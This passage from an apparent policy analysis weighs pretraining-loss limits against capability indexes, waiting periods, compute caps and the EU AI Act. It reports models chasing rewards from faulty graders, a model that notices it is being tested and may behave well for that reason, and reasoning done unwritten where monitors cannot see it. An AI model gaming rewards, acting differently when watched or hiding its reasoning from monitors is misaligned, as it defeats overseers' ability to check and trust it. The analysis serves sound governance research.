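The relationship between loss and ability also seems to change over time. 机器之心 reports that a METR analysis found OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Before that, Thezvi observes, loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more.

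The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could easily make their losses look worse to stay within a limit. They could change how training winds down at the end, add other training goals, or let the format of their training data drift from that of the test, which would be a deliberate distribution shift. The model would then predict the test text less well but be just as useful after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. By contrast, Kaplan argues that a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a capabilities index.

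The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a model can learn to chase rewards if some of them have faulty graders. His evidence includes an automated audit of misbehaviour in four recent models, in which lower scores are better. The second Chinese account, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the same scores: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with larger pretraining runs behaved better, and Kaplan believes they generalise better from training in good behaviour.

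The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan accepts that it is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. If it behaves well because it recognises the test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it. It has found that they can do more tasks this way, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to. Kaplan accepts that models can do more unwritten reasoning as loss falls, but replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

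### Which kinds of generalisation loss can register

Loss is an average over ordinary text or code, so it mainly reflects what is common there, including new combinations of familiar parts. Almost every program in OpenAI's code probably combines known functions in a way that no other program does, and a model that recombines them well will predict the next token better. Getting better at this kind of generalisation should therefore lower the loss, although learning more facts or common phrases can also lower it.

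An ability that matters at only a few points in a text hardly affects the average. Suppose a 100-token solution depends on one token. Model A gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the 99 routine tokens but only 0.01 to the deciding one. Model B gives 0.85 to each of the 100 tokens.

loss of A = −(99 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.01) ÷ 100 = 0.150

loss of B = −ln 0.85 = 0.163

A has the lower loss but would almost always take the wrong step, while B would usually take the right one. Problems that need a new method are likely to have this structure, because most of each solution is routine and the result depends on one unusual choice. PYMNTS reports a related warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

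Test loss may also barely reflect improvement on longer or harder tasks. A test set of ordinary code may contain few very long chains of dependent steps, so a model could become much better at them with little effect on its loss. The loss also barely measures robustness, because the test set contains each passage in only one wording.

Loss on code can partly measure the ability to learn a new task from examples, because code often establishes a convention that the model has to pick up and follow. But a single loss figure from one company's code does not show whether a model can learn a game without instructions.

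Cross-domain transfer is harder still, because lower loss on code may not come with better predictions about medicine or law. Testers could measure loss separately in each field, including some that developers do not train for. Lower loss in every field would be better evidence of broad progress than lower loss on code alone.

Pretraining loss cannot reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning taught DELTA's model to solve puzzles it had always failed, but by definition this did not change its pretraining loss. Tools and memory do not affect this loss either, although GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

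A limit on loss could therefore still be useful if unexpected abilities come mainly from pretraining. If the coverage view is right about later training, a developer under such a limit could add skills only by training for them one at a time, and would usually know which ones to test. But o1-preview's improvement on disguised block puzzles suggests that later training can also help models solve problems the developer did not specifically target.

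### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. According to IT之家, he proposes using an overall capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors working inside the companies, would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

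An overall score reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, but it can hide a specialised skill, such as breaking into networks, and targeted training can inflate the score. Kaplan's index could help people decide when a model needs closer testing, but it cannot replace tests for particular dangers.

Companies might also find it easier to understate such a score than Kaplan suggests. During testing, a company close to a limit could turn off settings like the two that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, then turn them on for its customers. This would not make the product worse, and the company could claim it had followed the standard procedure. The embedded evaluators would need to choose the harness themselves to prevent this.

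Tracking how much AI speeds up research avoids some of these problems, because it measures the effect directly instead of inferring it from test tasks. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". However, this kind of measure detects acceleration only after it has begun.

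### Waiting periods and limits on computing power

A company can also slow down without waiting for a test result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

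Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check either step. Anthropic is the only source for the original date and the new one, and it decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

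One advantage of a fixed wait over a threshold is that nobody has to guess which ability will be dangerous. Someone still has to interpret the tests that evaluators run during the wait. Two weeks is enough time for many short tests with new wordings, combinations and tools, but these could easily miss a danger that appears only in projects lasting months.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead restrict how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. The definition of that work has to cover projects that companies relabel to avoid the limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let harmful work through. The same preference for false alarms over misses justified pausing at a 2% probability of danger. Their limit needs no assumption about how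 test results generalise, but it cannot show when a model has become dangerous, so it could slow development too much at one time and too little at another.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports Pachocki's approach. He called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits.

### Adaptability in the EU AI Act

Existing laws mostly use the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that these laws largely assume models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, although companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer when they are used.

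Anthropic's disclosures show that the amount of computation used to train a model can be a poor guide to its ability. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Frontier safety laws in California and New York begin to apply at that threshold. Anthropic has been asking since June for it to be lowered to 10²⁵.

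The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, computation and number of users. They also cover benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks".

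Annex XIII therefore takes a form of generalisation into account, but it does not define adaptability or set a threshold for it. A regulator could measure adaptability by giving a model newly invented tasks and counting the examples or attempts it needs, as ARC-AGI-3 does with actions in a game. The regulator would then have to decide which tools and memory to allow, and whether a model that had practised on thousands of similar games should count as adaptable.
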